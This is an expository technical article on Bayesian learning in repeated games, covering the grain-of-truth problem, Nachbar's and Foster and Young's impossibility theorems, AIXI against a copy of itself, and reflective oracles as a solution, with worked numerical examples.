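- Each agent knows its own reward for every combination of actions. It need not know the other agents' rewards.
- All agents see every action after each round, which game theorists call perfect monitoring.
- Each agent treats the other agents' policies as independent of one another. This matters only when there are three or more agents.
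- Each agent's policy is Bayes-optimal, with discounted rewards.
- Beliefs satisfy absolute continuity, the condition for merging, so no agent gives probability zero to an event whose actual probability is positive.

Then for every ε above zero, with probability one, there is a round after which the agents play almost as they would in some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. "Almost" means that the two probability distributions over future play differ by at most a small amount set by ε.

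The proof starts from Blackwell and Dubins's merging theorem, which implies that each agent's forecasts of the whole future of the game eventually become accurate. A Bayes-optimal agent keeps responding optimally to its updated beliefs, so once those beliefs are nearly right, each agent is nearly best responding to what the others actually do.

This argument has a gap, because the agents learn only about histories that occur. Suppose two agents both cooperate unconditionally, and each wrongly believes that the other follows g_∞. Neither tests this belief by defecting, so neither discovers that defection would go unpunished. These policies are not a Nash equilibrium, since either agent could gain by defecting. Kalai and Lehrer fill the gap by changing the policies at histories that never occur to match what the agents believe. In this example, both policies become g_∞. Together they form an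 equilibrium, and the agents' actual play doesn't change.

The theorem therefore concerns how agents play, and their beliefs about untested actions can stay wrong forever. It also allows any equilibrium of the repeated game. With the rewards above, permanent cooperation is one such equilibrium if the discount factor is at least 1/3, although defection is the only equilibrium of a single round.

Knowing the rewards lets the agents avoid the trap in the two-lever example, where an agent never tries the better lever because it doesn't know that lever's reward. Absolute continuity is the most demanding assumption. Suppose the agent's prior gives g_∞ no weight and each g_t weight 2^(−(t+1)). Every finite run of cooperation still has positive probability. But after any number of cooperative rounds, the agent assigns probability 1/2 to its opponent defecting next, so it never learns to predict an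 opponent who cooperates forever.

A simple way to guarantee absolute continuity is to give positive prior weight to each opponent's actual policy, a condition Kalai and Lehrer call a grain of truth. The weight can be tiny, but a Bayesian opponent plays a best response to its own beliefs, so the prior has to include whichever best response it would choose.

### What happens when tit-for-tat joins the class

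*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that if tit-for-tat is added to the trigger class, some best responses fall outside the class. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's previous action.

Suppose an agent assigns probability of about 0.8 to g_1, which defects from round 2 onwards, about 0.2 to tit-for-tat, and the tiny remainder to other policies. With a discount factor of 0.9, its best plan is to cooperate in round 1 and defect in round 2. If the other agent also defects in round 2, the agent defects forever. If the other agent cooperates in round 2, it is almost certainly playing tit-for-tat and will defect in round 3 in retaliation. The agent should then cooperate in round 3, accept a reward of 0, and keep cooperating.

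This plan has an expected total reward of about 15.3. The best policy in the enlarged class, which is to cooperate until the other agent defects, has an expected total of about 14.9. No trigger policy returns to cooperation after a defection, and tit-for-tat would not have defected in round 2, so the best plan is not in the class. Two agents who reason like this may each use a policy to which the other assigns probability zero.

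Leike and colleagues regard this as typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers. The trigger class is an exception because its members are so unforgiving that there is almost nothing to learn about them.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two agents each show one side of a coin. Agent 1 gets a reward of 1 if the sides match, and agent 2 gets 1 if they differ. The other agent gets 0. In the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, each agent shows heads with probability 1/2. An agent that does this wins half the rounds on average, whatever its opponent does.

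Suppose both agents follow deterministic policies and learn to predict each other. Agent 2 can predict agent 1's next action, so its best response is to show the opposite side and win. Agent 1 can predict this too, so it expects to lose every round. Tossing a coin would win half of them, so agent 1's policy is not a best response. Two agents with deterministic policies therefore cannot learn to predict each other and both play best responses in this game.

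*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) gives an example with only three policies: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin toss in every round. Suppose each agent gives all three equal prior weight. If both show heads in round 1, agent 1's belief in "always heads" rises to 2/3, and it expects heads again with probability 5/6, so it plans to keep showing heads. Agent 2 reasons in the same way and switches to tails.

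Agent 1 has now seen heads and then tails, which is consistent only with a fair coin. Against a fair coin every action is equally good, so it may as well continue with heads. Agent 2 keeps showing tails and wins every round from the second onwards, while Agent 1 remains certain that its opponent is tossing a fair coin. Both agents are Bayes-optimal, but each uses a policy that reacts to the first round, and neither gave such a policy any prior weight.

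A richer prior can fail in the same way, even in a game where the agents' interests coincide. Suppose the two drivers on the narrow road each assume that the other is a coin with an unknown bias, and predict with Laplace's rule. When the rule gives left and right equal probability, the first driver picks left and the second picks right, so they fail to match on day 1. Each then expects the other to repeat its choice and moves to that side, so they fail again on day 2. The counts are now level and the cycle repeats. Neither driver behaves like a coin, because each produces the alternating sequence that defeats Laplace's rule. Game theorists call this way of learning fictitious play.

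### Nachbar's theorem

Nachbar proved that such failures are not peculiar to small or badly chosen classes. He published his first theorem in 1997, and Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extended it to agents who randomise and only approximately maximise their reward. Wyeth and colleagues summarise the result as a conflict between four conditions on a class of policies:

- **Learnability.** When both agents use policies from the class, each learns to predict the other's actions.
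- **Caution and symmetry.** The class is closed under simple changes. If it contains a policy, it also contains the policy that does the same calculation and then swaps heads and tails, and both agents can use either.
- **Purity.** For every policy in the class that randomises, the class contains a deterministic policy that only takes actions to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
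- **Consistency.** For every ε above zero, each agent has a policy in the class that is within ε of a best response to its beliefs.

In matching pennies and many other games, no beliefs satisfy all four conditions at once. The proof uses what Nachbar calls an evil twin. Take any deterministic policy s that agent 1 might use. By caution and symmetry, agent 2's policies include one that computes each move of s and shows the opposite side. Against this twin, agent 1 loses every round. By learnability, agent 1 would learn to predict these losses and realise that it could do better by tossing a coin. So s cannot be a best response to agent 1's beliefs, even if agent 2 never uses the twin, because the proof only requires that agent 1 would learn to predict it.

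Randomising doesn't avoid the contradiction, because a Bayes-optimal agent randomises only between actions it considers equally good. If a randomising policy is optimal, every deterministic policy its random choices could produce is also optimal. By purity, one of these policies is in the class, and the evil twin rules it out. The contradiction also holds for approximate best responses that are close enough to optimal, though the error bound is looser. For example, if the discount factor is 0.9 and the fixed probability in the purity condition is 0.1, a randomising policy within ε of optimal yields a deterministic one within 100ε.

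The proof needs a game in which being predictable hurts an agent. In matching pennies, an agent whose action the opponent can foresee is guaranteed only 0, while tossing a coin guarantees an average of 1/2. The theorem holds for every discount factor in games where randomizing raises the guaranteed payoff in this way, including rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games. In other games it holds for sufficiently impatient agents, as long as neither agent has an action that is at least as good as every alternative whatever the opponent does. The theorem doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma because defection is such an action.

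Caution and symmetry are hard to reject, because a prudent agent who can imagine a policy should be able to imagine the same policy with the actions swapped. Every class defined by a standard limit on complexity satisfies them. *Belief Learning*, a survey article, gives the example of policies that remember only the last k rounds. An agent with a suitable prior over these policies can learn to predict any of them, but its own best response needs a memory longer than k. Raising k doesn't help, because the best response then needs an even longer memory. The class of all policies that a computer can run has the same problem, even if the computer can toss coins. A Bayesian agent can learn to predict each of these policies, but no computer can run the agent's best response.

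Nachbar concludes from this that no beliefs let a rational agent avoid naivety entirely. An agent is naive if it finds a policy optimal but doesn't consider it possible that its opponent uses the same policy. Suppose two agents each want to choose a different action from the other. If both use the same deterministic policy, they always choose alike. An agent that learned to predict such an opponent would do better by choosing a different action, so the shared policy would not be optimal.

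The theorem does not rule out learning. If two agents are already in a Nash equilibrium and believe they are, they predict each other and respond optimally, but their beliefs leave out the simple variants that caution requires. Nachbar concludes that agents can learn an equilibrium only if they have partly coordinated their beliefs before play begins. Norman (2022), in *The possibility of Bayesian learning in repeated games*, accepts the inconsistency but argues that Bayesian agents can still converge to a Nash equilibrium. Of the four conditions, purity seems the least essential to a sensible prior, and it is the one that the class built with reflective oracles does not satisfy.

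### Foster and Young's theorem

Nachbar's theorem restricts which policies the agents consider possible, but Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved a result that holds for any beliefs and any method of learning from observed actions. They imagine two people playing matching pennies for snacks. The prize is an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on the two coins. Neither player knows exactly how much the other likes each prize.

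The theorem starts with a two-player game in which one agent's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium uses all the actions. Before play begins, each reward is shifted by an independent draw from a continuous distribution on a narrow interval around zero. Each agent knows its own rewards but not the other's, and the rewards stay fixed from round to round. If the interval is narrow enough, then with probability one at least one agent never learns to predict the other, and play never settles close to a Nash equilibrium. Learning to predict only requires the average squared error of an agent's next-round forecasts to shrink to zero, which allows occasional bad forecasts.

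The proof is simplest for agents who care only about the current round. Suppose agent 2 gets 1.02 for winning with tails, 0.99 for winning with heads, and nothing for losing. It is willing to randomise only if the two actions have equal expected rewards, which happens only when it predicts that agent 1 will show heads with probability exactly 0.99/2.01, or about 0.4925. If it predicts a slightly higher probability, it shows tails for certain.

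Agent 2's own rewards contain no information about agent 1's, so its forecast depends only on its learning rule and the history. There are countably many finite histories, so agent 2 can make only countably many forecasts. Because its rewards are drawn from a continuous range, the probability that any of these forecasts leaves it exactly indifferent between actions is zero. Agent 2 therefore never randomises, and neither does agent 1. Two agents who act deterministically and respond optimally cannot both have good forecasts, so the earlier conflict applies in every round.

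The proof is longer for patient agents, since they might follow predictable deterministic patterns to earn later rewards. Foster and Young show that if both agents forecast well over a long enough stretch, neither can expect to gain much from the other. Both must then randomise in every round of the stretch, because a predictable agent would let the other gain. An agent that randomises throughout must be indifferent between repeating one action for the whole stretch and repeating the other. If all but one of its payoff parameters are fixed, at most one value of the remaining parameter produces this indifference, and the chance of drawing that value is again zero.

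The theorem depends on exact optimisation and a continuous range of rewards. Its proof does not cover agents that accept any action within a small ε of the best, because they can randomise without an exact tie. *Belief Learning* adds that if the ordinary matching-pennies rewards have positive probability and are the actual rewards, agents who learn to predict each other do end up choosing each action with probability 1/2. The proof also exposes a puzzle about Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, which requires Bayesian agents to end up randomising in matching pennies. A Bayes-optimal agent never has a positive reason to randomise, so some mechanism has to keep the agents exactly indifferent between their actions.

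Under fictitious play in matching pennies, each agent shows heads half the time in the long run, as in the equilibrium. An observer who only counted heads and tails might miss the failure and conclude that the agents had learned to play the equilibrium, although neither ever chose at random.

### AIXI against a copy of itself

When two copies of AIXI play matching pennies, the first copy's environment consists of the rules and the second copy. After each history, the second copy's action determines which of the first copy's actions gets reward 1 and which gets 0. If this environment were lower semicomputable, a program could compute the second copy's action by raising lower bounds on the probabilities of the two rewards until one bound passed 1/2. But AIXI's policy is not even limit computable, so the environment is not lower semicomputable and is not among AIXI's hypotheses.

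AIXI's guarantees then no longer hold, except for the regret bound relative to environments in the class. Its estimate of the value of its own policy need not converge to the true value, because the proof assumes that the true environment has positive weight. Two copies can still predict each other well in some cases. If both always defect in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, some computable environment produces exactly the same percepts. In matching pennies, however, if the copies know the rules and break ties in a fixed way, their policies are deterministic, so they cannot both predict well and respond well.

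Adding the missing environment to the class would not solve the problem. AIXI is defined as the optimal agent for a particular class of environments, so enlarging the class changes the agent, and the larger class need not contain an environment that includes a copy of the new agent. Approximate optimality isn't enough either, because the approximately optimal version of AIXI is limit computable, which still puts it outside AIXI's hypothesis class. If the class were enlarged to include every limit-computable environment, the new mixture would not be limit computable, by Putnam's argument with a halting oracle.

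### The grain-of-truth problem

Wyeth and colleagues state the general problem in terms of a class of policies P and a class of games G. A game specifies the probability of every agent's observations and rewards, given the history and all the agents' latest actions. The game and the other agents' policies together form agent i's environment, μ_i. The agent's beliefs about that environment are a mixture, ξ_i.

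The classes contain a grain of truth, in the weak form, if two conditions hold for every agent i, every game in G and every choice of the other agents' policies from P:

1. The true environment μ_i is absolutely continuous with respect to the agent's beliefs ξ_i.
2. Some Bayes-optimal policy for ξ_i is in P.

The strong form keeps the second condition but replaces the first. It requires μ_i to be one of the hypotheses in the mixture, with weight w(μ_i) > 0. The mixture then dominates μ_i, so the strong form implies the weak one.

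The converse fails. Suppose a predictor is certain that a coin is fair, but toss n lands heads with probability 1/2 + 1/(n+2). This bias fades fast enough for absolute continuity to hold, so the predictor's forecasts merge with the truth. Yet the true probability that the first N tosses all land heads is (N+3)(N+4)/12 times the probability the predictor assigns. This ratio grows without limit, so the predictor's distribution cannot be a mixture that gives the true coin positive weight.

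The weak form is enough for Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, where the agents know which game they are playing. Wyeth and colleagues need a version of the strong form for agents that must also learn the game.

Some solutions are easy but unhelpful. If P contains only the policies of one Nash equilibrium, both forms hold, but the agents have nothing to learn. The trigger class satisfies the strong form for any prior that gives every member positive weight, but only in the prisoner's dilemma. The class of all policies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, and no prior lets an agent learn to predict every member.

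The grain-of-truth problem is to find a class between these extremes that is large enough to represent real uncertainty about other agents. A natural minimum requirement is that the class contain every computable policy. Nachbar's theorem shows that it must then contain uncomputable policies too, because in games like matching pennies the best responses to a prior over all computable policies are not computable. *fixed points in mortal population games* suggests infra-Bayesianism, which allows an agent's models of the world to be partial, as a possible way around the problem. Within ordinary Bayesian theory, the first large class that works appeared 22 years after Kalai and Lehrer's paper.

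## Reflective oracles: machines that can ask about their own behaviour

A machine can use an oracle to find out which of two outputs, 0 or 1, it is more likely to give, and then give the other. The oracle is a device that answers questions about the output probabilities of machines, including machines that consult the same oracle. The machine queries whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. This query requires the machine's own code, which any program can obtain by Kleene's second recursion theorem.

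Neither answer is consistent. If the oracle always answers yes, the machine always outputs 0, so the true answer is no. If the oracle always answers no, the machine always outputs 1, so the true answer is yes. This is also how Putnam's procedure defeats a computable predictor, and how a player in matching pennies beats an opponent whose move they can foresee.

But the oracle could answer each question at random, independently of its other answers. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

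| Probability that the oracle answers yes | Probability that the machine outputs 1 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | borderline |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | yes |

Only r = 1/2 works. The machine's probability of outputting 1 is then exactly at the threshold, so neither answer is wrong. If the threshold is 0.3 instead, the oracle must answer yes with probability 0.7, so that the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

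In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) proved that a single oracle can answer all such questions consistently. According to jessicata's *Forum Digest* (2015), Fallenstein started with a version in formal logic, and Christiano suggested using Turing machines instead. In an early version, the oracle had to answer 0 about any machine that never halts. Leaving those answers partly free made a form of Solomonoff induction much simpler to define.

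### The definition

A query consists of a machine T, an input string x and a threshold p, which is a fraction between 0 and 1. P₁ is the probability that T outputs 1 on input x, and P₀ is the probability that it outputs 0. T may toss coins and consult the oracle, so both probabilities depend on the oracle's answers. If T sometimes runs forever, P₀ and P₁ sum to less than 1.

The oracle is reflective if every T and x have a crossover point q that satisfies

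P₁ ≤ q ≤ 1 − P₀

and the oracle answers 1 (yes) whenever p is below q and 0 (no) whenever p is above q. When p equals q, it may give either answer, with any probabilities. If T always halts with an output of 0 or 1, then q is simply P₁.

Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.5, 0 with probability 0.3, and runs forever with probability 0.2. Then q can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. If q is 0.6, the oracle in effect completes T into a distribution by splitting the missing 0.2 equally between the two outputs, so 1 has probability 0.6 and 0 has probability 0.4. Solomonoff's normalisation would give 0.625 and 0.375, because it preserves the ratio between the two probabilities. Completion need not preserve that ratio, but it never lowers either probability.

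A machine can find q by binary search. It first queries the oracle at the threshold 1/2, then at 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Each query halves the interval that contains q, so 20 queries locate it to within one millionth. If a threshold equals q, the answer may be random, but q is an endpoint of both halves, so the search still converges to it. The search uses T's description and never runs T, so it works even when T runs forever.

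A machine could try to bring back the paradox by searching for its own crossover point q until it has determined which side of 1/2 q lies on, then giving the less likely output. If q were above 1/2, the machine would always output 0, so q would be 0. If q were below 1/2, it would always output 1, so q would be 1. The only consistent value is q = 1/2. In that case, 1/2 remains an endpoint of the search interval forever, so the machine never finishes searching and never outputs anything. Because there is no output to contradict it, the oracle can set q to 1/2.

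### The fixed-point proof

To prove that a reflective oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues treat the oracle's answers and the machines' behaviour as one system with infinitely many unknowns. Each query has an unknown probability that the oracle answers 1. Each machine, at each stage of its computation, has an unknown value that stands for the probability that it will output 1. Given any trial set of numbers, these rules produce a revised set:

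- The oracle's revised answer to a query is 1 if the machine's value is above the threshold and 0 if it is below. If the two are equal, any probability of answering 1 will do.
- A machine that halts has value 1 or 0, according to its output.
- If a machine's next step is an ordinary one, its revised value is the trial value of the state it moves to.
- If the next step is a coin toss or an oracle call, the revised value is the average of the trial values of the two possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

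If the rules can return a set of numbers unchanged, that set is a fixed point and describes a reflective oracle. For a machine that may not halt, the value at a fixed point is at least the probability that the machine outputs 1 and at most one minus the probability that it outputs 0, as the definition requires.

A version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem for infinitely many unknowns guarantees that a fixed point exists. Its main conditions are that every oracle has at least one permitted revision, that any weighted average of two permitted revisions of the same oracle is also permitted, and that if a sequence of oracles and a corresponding sequence of permitted revisions both converge, the limiting revision is permitted for the limiting oracle.

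The self-defeating machine shows why these conditions matter. On a graph of the oracle's probability of answering 1 against the machine's value, the oracle's rule is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the value 1/2, with a vertical segment at the jump because any probability is allowed there. The machine's rule is a straight line sloping down from 1 to 0, which crosses the vertical segment halfway up. If the oracle could give only fixed answers, the vertical segment would be missing and the line would not meet the step, so no answer would satisfy both rules.

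This proof does not show how to find the oracle. For some finite sets of queries, Fallenstein and colleagues turn the problem into a game. One player per query chooses the oracle's answer, and other players supply independent copies of that choice. Any algorithm that finds a Nash equilibrium of the game also finds suitable answers. With n queries and at most B oracle calls per machine, the game needs n · (2B + 1) players, which is three for the self-defeating machine.

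### A search that converges to a reflective oracle

A program can also approach a reflective oracle for all queries at once. Leike and colleagues proved this in 2016 using a search through finite tables of answers. The program lists all the queries in some order. At stage k, it considers tables that give each of the first k queries an answer probability that is a multiple of 2^(−k). There are 729 such tables at stage 3, where each of the three queries has nine possible values, and about 10^30 at stage 10.

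To test a table, the program runs the machine in each of the k queries for k steps, taking the oracle's answers from the table. It slightly reduces the probability of each answer to allow for rounding, so the results are lower bounds on the machines' true output probabilities. A table fails if these bounds already contradict it. For example, if a machine outputs 1 with probability at least 0.6, the table fails unless it answers 1 with certainty at the threshold 0.5.

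When a table passes, the program looks for a table at the next stage that also passes and changes the earlier entries by at most 2^(−k−1). If there is none, it backtracks and tries a different table. The search can't run out of tables, because a reflective oracle exists and rounding its answers gives a passing table at every stage. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the program backtracks to it only finitely often, and its choice there eventually settles. The settled tables converge to a reflective oracle.

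The program can't determine which choices are final, because a table may fail only after some machine has run for a very long time. The search therefore makes the oracle limit computable but gives no rate of convergence. It also depends on the fixed-point proof, which guarantees that a reflective oracle exists.

### Why a reflective oracle is not a halting oracle

The obvious way to solve the halting problem with a reflective oracle fails. One could build a machine that runs a program and then outputs 1, and query the oracle about this machine with threshold 1/2. If the program halts, the oracle must answer 1. But the oracle may also answer 1 if the program runs forever, because the machine then has no output and its crossover point can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

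Leike and colleagues prove that no cleverer query works for every reflective oracle. Their argument also shows that a reflective oracle can't be computable. If it were, a machine could calculate the oracle's answer about that machine without consulting the oracle, and then do the opposite. The calculation involves no randomness, so the machine would always give the same output, leading to the original contradiction again.

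Now suppose that some method could use any reflective oracle to decide whether programs halt. A machine with the limit computable reflective oracle could then use this method as a halting oracle, which is enough to compute anything limit computable. The machine could therefore compute the reflective oracle's answer about itself, and the same contradiction would follow.

Some reflective oracles contain information about halting. Wyeth and colleagues point out that an oracle can assign any distribution to the output of a machine that never halts, including one that encodes the solution to the halting problem. So not every reflective oracle is limit computable, but the definition doesn't require this extra information.

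### First step: a mixture that belongs to its own class

Fix one reflective oracle. The reflective class consists of the completed distributions of all the machines that consult it. This class combines properties that neither of the two earlier classes has together:

| Class | Can a program list it? | Do all members keep their full probability? | Does it contain a member that dominates the rest? |
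|---|---|---|---|
| Computable measures | No | Yes | No |
| Lower semicomputable semimeasures | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reflective class | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the prior weights are computable and sum to one, a machine with the oracle can calculate the mixture's predictions, because it can find each member's probabilities by binary search. In *Reflective Variants*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) had already defined versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI with reflective oracles. They sampled from the mixture by drawing hypotheses at random and rejecting those that failed to match the data.

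Solomonoff's weights 2^(−K) are harder to use because a program can only approximate them from below, and they sum to less than one. The mixture's prediction is then one rising estimate divided by another, so it may go down as well as up. Wyeth and colleagues get round this with a machine Q that refers to its own completed distribution, Q̄. After the string x, Q outputs the symbol a with probability

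[Σ w(ν) · ν(xa)] / Q̄(x)

where the sum runs over all members ν of the reflective class. A machine can approximate the top of this fraction from below and find the bottom to any precision by binary search, so it can approximate the whole fraction from below. That is enough to sample from it. The definition isn't circular, because Q̄(x) depends only on what Q does after strings shorter than x.

Completion never lowers a probability, so

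Q̄(xa) ≥ Q̄(x) · [Σ w(ν) · ν(xa)] / Q̄(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(xa)

The two copies of Q̄(x) cancel, and Q̄ dominates every member of the class, itself included.

For example, suppose the only hypotheses are "all ones", with weight 1/2, and a fair coin, with weight 1/4. At the first step, Q outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, outputs 0 with probability 1/8, and otherwise runs forever. Suppose the oracle raises the probability of 1 to 3/4. The weighted sum for the string 11 is 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16, so after a 1, Q outputs another 1 with probability (9/16) / (3/4) = 3/4. The completed probability of 11 is therefore at least 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, which equals the weighted sum.

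Putnam's construction does not defeat this predictor. Let D be a machine that uses the oracle at each step to check whether Q̄ gives the next bit a probability above 1/2 of being 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Whenever this probability is above or below 1/2, D's output is certain and Q̄ loses more than one bit relative to D. D's distribution is in the class, so dominance limits the expected number of such steps to the length of D's description in bits. At all other steps the probability is exactly 1/2, the oracle's answer may be random, and in the long run D's output is as unpredictable as a fair coin.

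### Second step: an optimal policy that belongs to the class

If the game is computable and the other agents' policies are in the reflective class, a machine with the oracle can calculate the probabilities of an agent's environment and the value of each action, meaning the highest expected discounted reward the agent can get after taking it. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards more than 66 steps ahead carry less than a thousandth of the total weight, so a finite calculation gives the value to within 0.001, and longer calculations can reach any desired precision.

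Ties are an obstacle here, as they are for AIXI, because estimates can never confirm that two values are exactly equal. The oracle removes this obstacle with a single query. Let V(a) and V(b) be the values of two actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent constructs a machine that outputs 1 with probability

(V(a) − V(b) + 1) / 2

and asks the oracle about this machine with threshold 1/2. It takes action a if the answer is 1 and action b if the answer is 0.

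If V(a) = 0.7 and V(b) = 0.6, the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.55. This is above 1/2, so the oracle answers 1 every time and the agent takes action a. If the values are 0.6001 and 0.6, the probability is 0.50005 and the oracle still answers 1 every time. If both values are 0.6, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, but both actions are then optimal. With more than two actions, the agent compares each new action with the best so far, so choosing among four actions takes three queries.

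The machine has to output 1 with a probability that the agent can only estimate. It can do this by generating the binary digits of a random number one at a time and refining its estimate of the probability until it is clear whether the random number or the probability is larger. With probability one, this takes finitely many steps.

*Reflective Oracles* introduced this query for a single decision. Leike and colleagues used it to prove that every environment in the reflective class has an optimal policy that a machine with the oracle can run. Deterministic optimal policies also exist, but usually no machine with the oracle can run them, because breaking ties in a fixed way requires recognising a tie.

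Together, the two steps solve the grain-of-truth problem for any computable game. Each agent can use a dominant mixture as its belief about each of the others. A machine with the oracle can then calculate the probabilities of the environment the agent expects, so the agent has a Bayes-optimal policy in the reflective class. The other agents' mixtures dominate that policy, so they give it positive weight. Wyeth and colleagues say that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove this for Kalai and Lehrer's setting, and they supply the missing construction. Their construction meets the conditions for Kalai and Lehrer's theorem on convergence to equilibrium, provided all the agents consult the same oracle.

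Agents with different sets of actions can't each have a separate oracle, because each oracle would have to answer questions about the others. Wyeth and colleagues therefore define one oracle that completes each machine according to the type of output it should produce, either an action or a percept.

### Between the computable and the limit computable

The reflective class contains every computable measure, because a machine can sample from such a measure without the oracle and completion leaves the measure unchanged. It also contains measures that are not computable, such as the dominant mixture Q̄. Q̄ learns every computable sequence, and by Putnam's argument no computable predictor can do that.

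With a limit computable oracle, every prediction in the class is limit computable, and so is the optimal policy from the second step. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI, by contrast, is not limit computable. The class still does not contain every limit computable measure. A machine with a halting oracle can calculate Q̄'s forecasts to within 0.01 without consulting the reflective oracle, and at each step print whichever symbol has the lower calculated probability. The resulting sequence is limit computable, but Q̄'s log loss is at least 0.97 bits on every symbol, so the class does not contain the measure that gives this sequence probability 1.

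Which measures the class contains depends on the choice of reflective oracle. Computable measures belong to it for every choice, and Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any others do.

### Rules that cover only some of the bits

The dominant mixture is also useful for pure prediction. Solomonoff's unnormalised prior can fail to learn the copying rule, in which each even-position bit repeats the bit before it. In a paper dated August 2026, Kusum proved that the reflective predictor learns this rule and every other computable rule that fixes only some of the bits.

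The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that repeats the predictor's forecasts at odd positions and assigns probability 1 to the correct copy at even positions. A machine with the oracle can calculate these forecasts, so the hypothesis belongs to the reflective class and the predictor dominates it. The predictor's total loss therefore exceeds the hypothesis's by at most K + C bits on any sequence, where K is the length of the shortest program for the rule and C is a constant.

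The predictor and the hypothesis have the same loss at the odd positions, and the hypothesis has no loss at the even positions as long as the rule holds. So the predictor's losses on the copied bits sum to at most K + C, even if an adversary chooses the odd bits after seeing the forecasts.

The same bound limits the sum of the unsquared errors on copied bits to (K + C) · ln 2, or about 35 if K + C is 50. For the normalised prior N, Bauwens and Kuznetsov showed that this sum can grow without limit. The comparison doesn't work for the unnormalised prior M, whose forecasts are only limit computable. A hypothesis that repeats those forecasts at the odd positions need not be lower semicomputable, so M need not dominate it.

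Kusum's general theorem covers rules that only restrict the probability of a 1 to some interval. The comparison hypothesis then moves the predictor's forecast to the nearest point of the interval. If the rule requires a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, a forecast of 0.5 becomes 0.6, a forecast of 0.7 stays the same and a forecast of 0.9 becomes 0.8. Where the rule doesn't apply, the interval runs from 0 to 1, so every forecast stays the same.

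If the true probability lies in the interval, clamping lowers the expected log loss. Measured in natural logarithms, the reduction is at least twice the square of the distance the forecast moves. For example, if the true probability is 0.7, moving a forecast from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the expected loss by about 0.061, and twice the squared distance is 0.02. Dominance limits the total reduction, so

expected sum of (distance from the interval)² ≤ (K + C) · ln 2 / 2

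The bound has the same form as Solomonoff's, but here K measures only the complexity of the rule. The full source may be far more complex, or even uncomputable, as long as it follows the rule.

The theorem also covers random rules, such as "every third bit is 1 with probability 0.9". Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane asked in 2011 whether the normalised prior learns such rules. Kusum's theorem shows that the reflective predictor does, but it doesn't settle the question for the normalised prior. In 2017 the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy built a forecaster that learns from more general partial models, but she designed it specifically for that task. The reflective predictor needs no special design, although nobody can run it.

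### Calibration on every sequence

A predictor is calibrated if events it gives an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. Demski and Garrabrant warned that a Bayesian may not be calibrated when the truth is not among its hypotheses. Kusum proves that the reflective predictor is calibrated on every sequence, including those outside its hypothesis class.

The proof uses another comparison hypothesis. Suppose the predictor repeatedly gives a 1 probability 0.8, but ones actually follow 90% of the time. A hypothesis can copy the predictor except that it changes each forecast of 0.8 to 0.88. On average it gains

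0.9 · log₂(0.88/0.8) + 0.1 · log₂(0.12/0.2)

or about 0.05 bits per forecast. This hypothesis is also in the reflective class, so dominance limits its total gain. If the limit is 100 bits, the discrepancy cannot persist beyond about 2,000 such forecasts. If ones come too rarely, a hypothesis that lowers the forecasts gives a similar limit.

In the full result, the weighted frequency of ones approaches the weighted average of the forecasts within any range of forecasts that the predictor uses often enough. The weights must fade out gradually towards the ends of the range. Otherwise an adversary could break the result by printing a 0 after every forecast above 1/2 and a 1 after every other forecast, so that ones never follow a forecast between 0.5 and 0.6. Against this adversary, the reflective predictor's forecasts settle around 1/2, and only finitely many exceed 0.51.

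Calibrated forecasts can be uninformative. On a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1, a predictor that always forecasts 1/2 is calibrated too. The reflective predictor does better because its regret bound guarantees that it learns the alternation.

Both proofs rely on the reflective class containing every hypothesis that a program can compute from the predictor's forecasts. Kusum also constructs a dominant predictor for which, conversely, a program can compute every hypothesis in the class from the predictor's forecasts. The construction stores information about the hypotheses in the forecasts that follow the strings 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. No sequence begins with more than one of these strings, so at most one forecast changes on any sequence, which adds at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits to the total loss.

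## Matching pennies between reflective agents: what the solution guarantees

Two agents play matching pennies. Each has the other's program, and both can query the same reflective oracle. Each agent works out the value of heads and of tails against the other's policy, then chooses between them with a single oracle query. The two policies depend on each other, but both agents still reach a decision because the oracle answers queries about a program from its description, so neither agent has to run the other's program.

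Agent 1 wins if the sides match. If the oracle's answers led agent 1 to show heads with probability 0.6, tails would be better for agent 2, so the oracle would have to make agent 2 always show tails. Tails would then be better for agent 1 too, so the oracle would have to make agent 1 always show tails, which contradicts the 0.6. Every probability except 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction. If one agent shows heads with probability 1/2, the other agent's two actions have equal value, so the oracle may answer at random.

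*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that this construction works in every computable game, with any number of agents. The resulting policies form a subgame-perfect Nash equilibrium, so each policy is a best response even after histories that never occur in play.

### Bayesian agents who know the game

Agents who have each other's programs have nothing to learn, but the main theorem of Wyeth and colleagues for known games concerns agents who don't know each other's policies. These agents play a computable, infinitely repeated game in which they know their own rewards and see every action. Each agent's belief about each opponent is a dominant mixture over the reflective class, and each plays a Bayes-optimal policy. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies because every agent's optimal policy has positive weight in the others' beliefs. So for every ε > 0, play almost certainly comes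 close to some ε-Nash equilibrium.

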